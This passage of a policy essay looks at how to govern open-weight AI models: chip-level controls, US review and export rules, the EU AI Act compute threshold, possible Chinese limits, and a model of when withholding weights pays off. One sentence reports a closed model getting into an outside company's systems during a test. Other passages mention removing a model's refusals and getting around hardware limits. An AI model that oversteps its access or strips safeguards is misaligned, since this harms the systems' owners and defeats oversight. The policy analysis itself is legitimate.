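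The American Take It Down Act gives websites 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI fakes. This can limit how far an image spreads, but it doesn't help with images that offenders keep to themselves or share in encrypted groups.

These measures also protect people when a closed model's safeguards fail, so they are worth having whatever happens to open-weight AI. They work best when a crime requires the services of an identifiable company. Fraud and harassment often happen over ordinary phones and email, where harmful messages are harder to pick out.

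### Could the chip refuse?

Anyone can copy a file of weights, but very few companies can make advanced chips. NVIDIA designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that chips are therefore a better place to enforce rules than models.

Gomes's main example is FlexHEG, a proposal to seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing anything else about the run. Governments could update the rules later. A chip that is never online could hold an expiring licence and slow down if its owner didn't renew it.

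Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could copy them secretly. Chips would also have to check in at regular intervals or lose some of their capability. These rules are designed mainly for data centres, and probably none of them would affect a gaming PC running a 27B model.

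A rule for home machines would have to go further. One proposal is for graphics cards to block powerful models from loading without a safety certificate, much as browsers warn people about websites without a valid security certificate. The card would then have to identify what it was running.

NVIDIA has tried to limit one use of its gaming cards. In February 2021 it released a card that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored almost full speed on nearly all the limited cards. A language model would probably be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which is one well-known calculation. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the card does the same when it sharpens a game's graphics or runs a scientific simulation.

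Checking the file instead of the calculation would be simpler, but every compressed or fine-tuned version that people run at home is a different file. If the card accepted only official releases, it would block a lot of harmless work, and if it also accepted other certified files, a certifying body would have to judge hundreds of thousands of them, most from hobbyists. A user could also get around the card by running the model slowly on the computer's main processor or buying a chip from a company that doesn't take part.

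Existing machines are another difficulty. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when old cars stayed on the road for years while new ones met the stricter standard. Unlike those cars, the uncontrolled machines will become more capable for as long as they last. A gaming card from 2020, for example, can run far better models now than when its owner bought it.

The privacy objection is the most serious one for personal computers. People run models locally partly so that nobody can inspect their work, and a chip that checks every model on behalf of an outside authority weakens that assurance even if it reports very little. A government could also use the mechanism to block models whose output it dislikes. Spreading control of the rules among several countries, as Gomes proposes, would reduce that danger but would also slow agreement on the scheme. Chip-level checks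 seem worth developing for data centres, where the owners are few and already regulated, but for home computers the drawbacks look much clearer than the benefits.

### American policy is unsettled

The US government has encouraged developers to publish weights, including in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials told companies on 4 August that the review would last 30 days and cover only closed models. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

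The exemption seemed uncertain from the start. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had said the same day that they were considering including open-weight models. Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

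Exempting open-weight models from review is odd from a safety point of view, because a review before publication is the last chance to catch a problem. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a test. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would have needed no review under the exemption. Users' ability to remove an open-weight model's safeguards is a good reason to test it with them removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though some people argue that it makes testing pointless.

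Including American open-weight models in the voluntary review would still leave out most of the strongest open-weight models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the exemption covered the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. But a voluntary review depends on developers' cooperation, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the review was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

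Export controls have a similar limit. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. It dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are chips and hosting, but controls on those don't affect someone who already has a suitable computer.

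A stricter American policy would meet resistance. Just Security criticised a proposal to restrict American developers' open-weight releases, saying the country needs a positive strategy rather than coercion. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Developers might also challenge a ban under the First Amendment, and courts haven't settled whether publishing weights counts as speech.

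### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act applies to open-weight models. Developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the other documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026.

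A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used per token count. It is then possible to work out how much text a model can learn from before it reaches the threshold:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion |
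| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used a similar amount for Qwen3.8 27B, that model falls below the threshold. Most models that fit on a gaming card probably do too. GLM-5.2 may also fall below it, even though it was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, but it has to decide to do so.

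Gomes identifies a second gap in the Act, which gives someone who modifies a model a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, accepts that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it asks them instead to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is sensible, but it relies on the kinds of built-in safeguards that users can most easily remove.

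### China could do the most to slow open-weight models

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so a decision by the Chinese government could affect these models more than anything the US or EU does. Potkin's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had spent a month talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on foreign access. The talks covered unreleased models. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce hosted the meetings.

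The reports, which rest on three unnamed people, describe a plan to protect Chinese technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks included tougher penalties for stealing that technology. Preventing misuse abroad doesn't seem to have been the main aim, but a ban on publishing the best weights would still have that effect. Chinese companies have kept publishing weights so far. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

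Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what a halt would change. Without the Chinese models, the open-weight lag in early December would have been 177 days instead of 93, so the safeguards on hosted closed models might protect new capabilities for nearly twice as long. American and European developers might publish stronger models to fill the gap, or they might fall further behind because they could no longer learn from Chinese ones.

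### When is it worth withholding weights?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* tries to weigh these considerations in a single calculation. It compares four policies that a developer could follow: keep the model on a server, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. The result for each policy is

**welfare = benefits over time − harm over time − a one-time loss**

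where the one-time loss covers harm that lasts because nobody can recall the copies. The calculation discounts later benefits and harm by 35% a year. Harm increases when sophisticated attackers gain on defenders, and increases faster as the gap widens. Misuse by opportunists adds to it separately. Safeguards in published weights deter 62% of that misuse in the main example, but they have no effect on sophisticated attackers, who can remove them.

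If the developer withholds its model, attackers and defenders each look for a substitute and find one at the constant rates described earlier. Those rates include the possibility of getting a similar model from a rival developer.

In the paper's main example, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years comes out best, narrowly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Keeping the model on a server comes third. But across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, permanent hosting in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of values tested, so they aren't probabilities. Hosting's share rose to 32.3% with a wider range and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one.

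The part about head starts is more useful. A head start works if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

**μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

The main example sets μ at 2.5, which means that defenders need about five months on average, and λ at 0.95. The formula then gives:

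| Head start | Chance that a typical selected defender is ready in time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Six months | 60% |
| 1.72 years | 72% |

A two-week delay like GLM-5.3's therefore achieves little unless defenders move much faster than the paper assumes. The table also shows that a very long delay adds little, because by then attackers have often found a substitute.

The paper's weakest assumption concerns rival developers. It treats attackers' and defenders' searches as independent, but when a rival publishes a similar model, both groups get it on the same day. Opportunists get it that day too, yet the paper's calculation assumes that hosting a model prevents 96% of opportunistic misuse for as long as the developer keeps it hosted, whatever other developers publish.

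If a rival published an equally capable model after six months, most of that benefit would disappear, because the first six months account for only about 16% of the total at the paper's discount rate. If every leading developer waited two years, the share would rise to about half. Withholding a model is therefore worth much more if competitors do the same, which would probably require the US-China cooperation that MacCarthy recommends.
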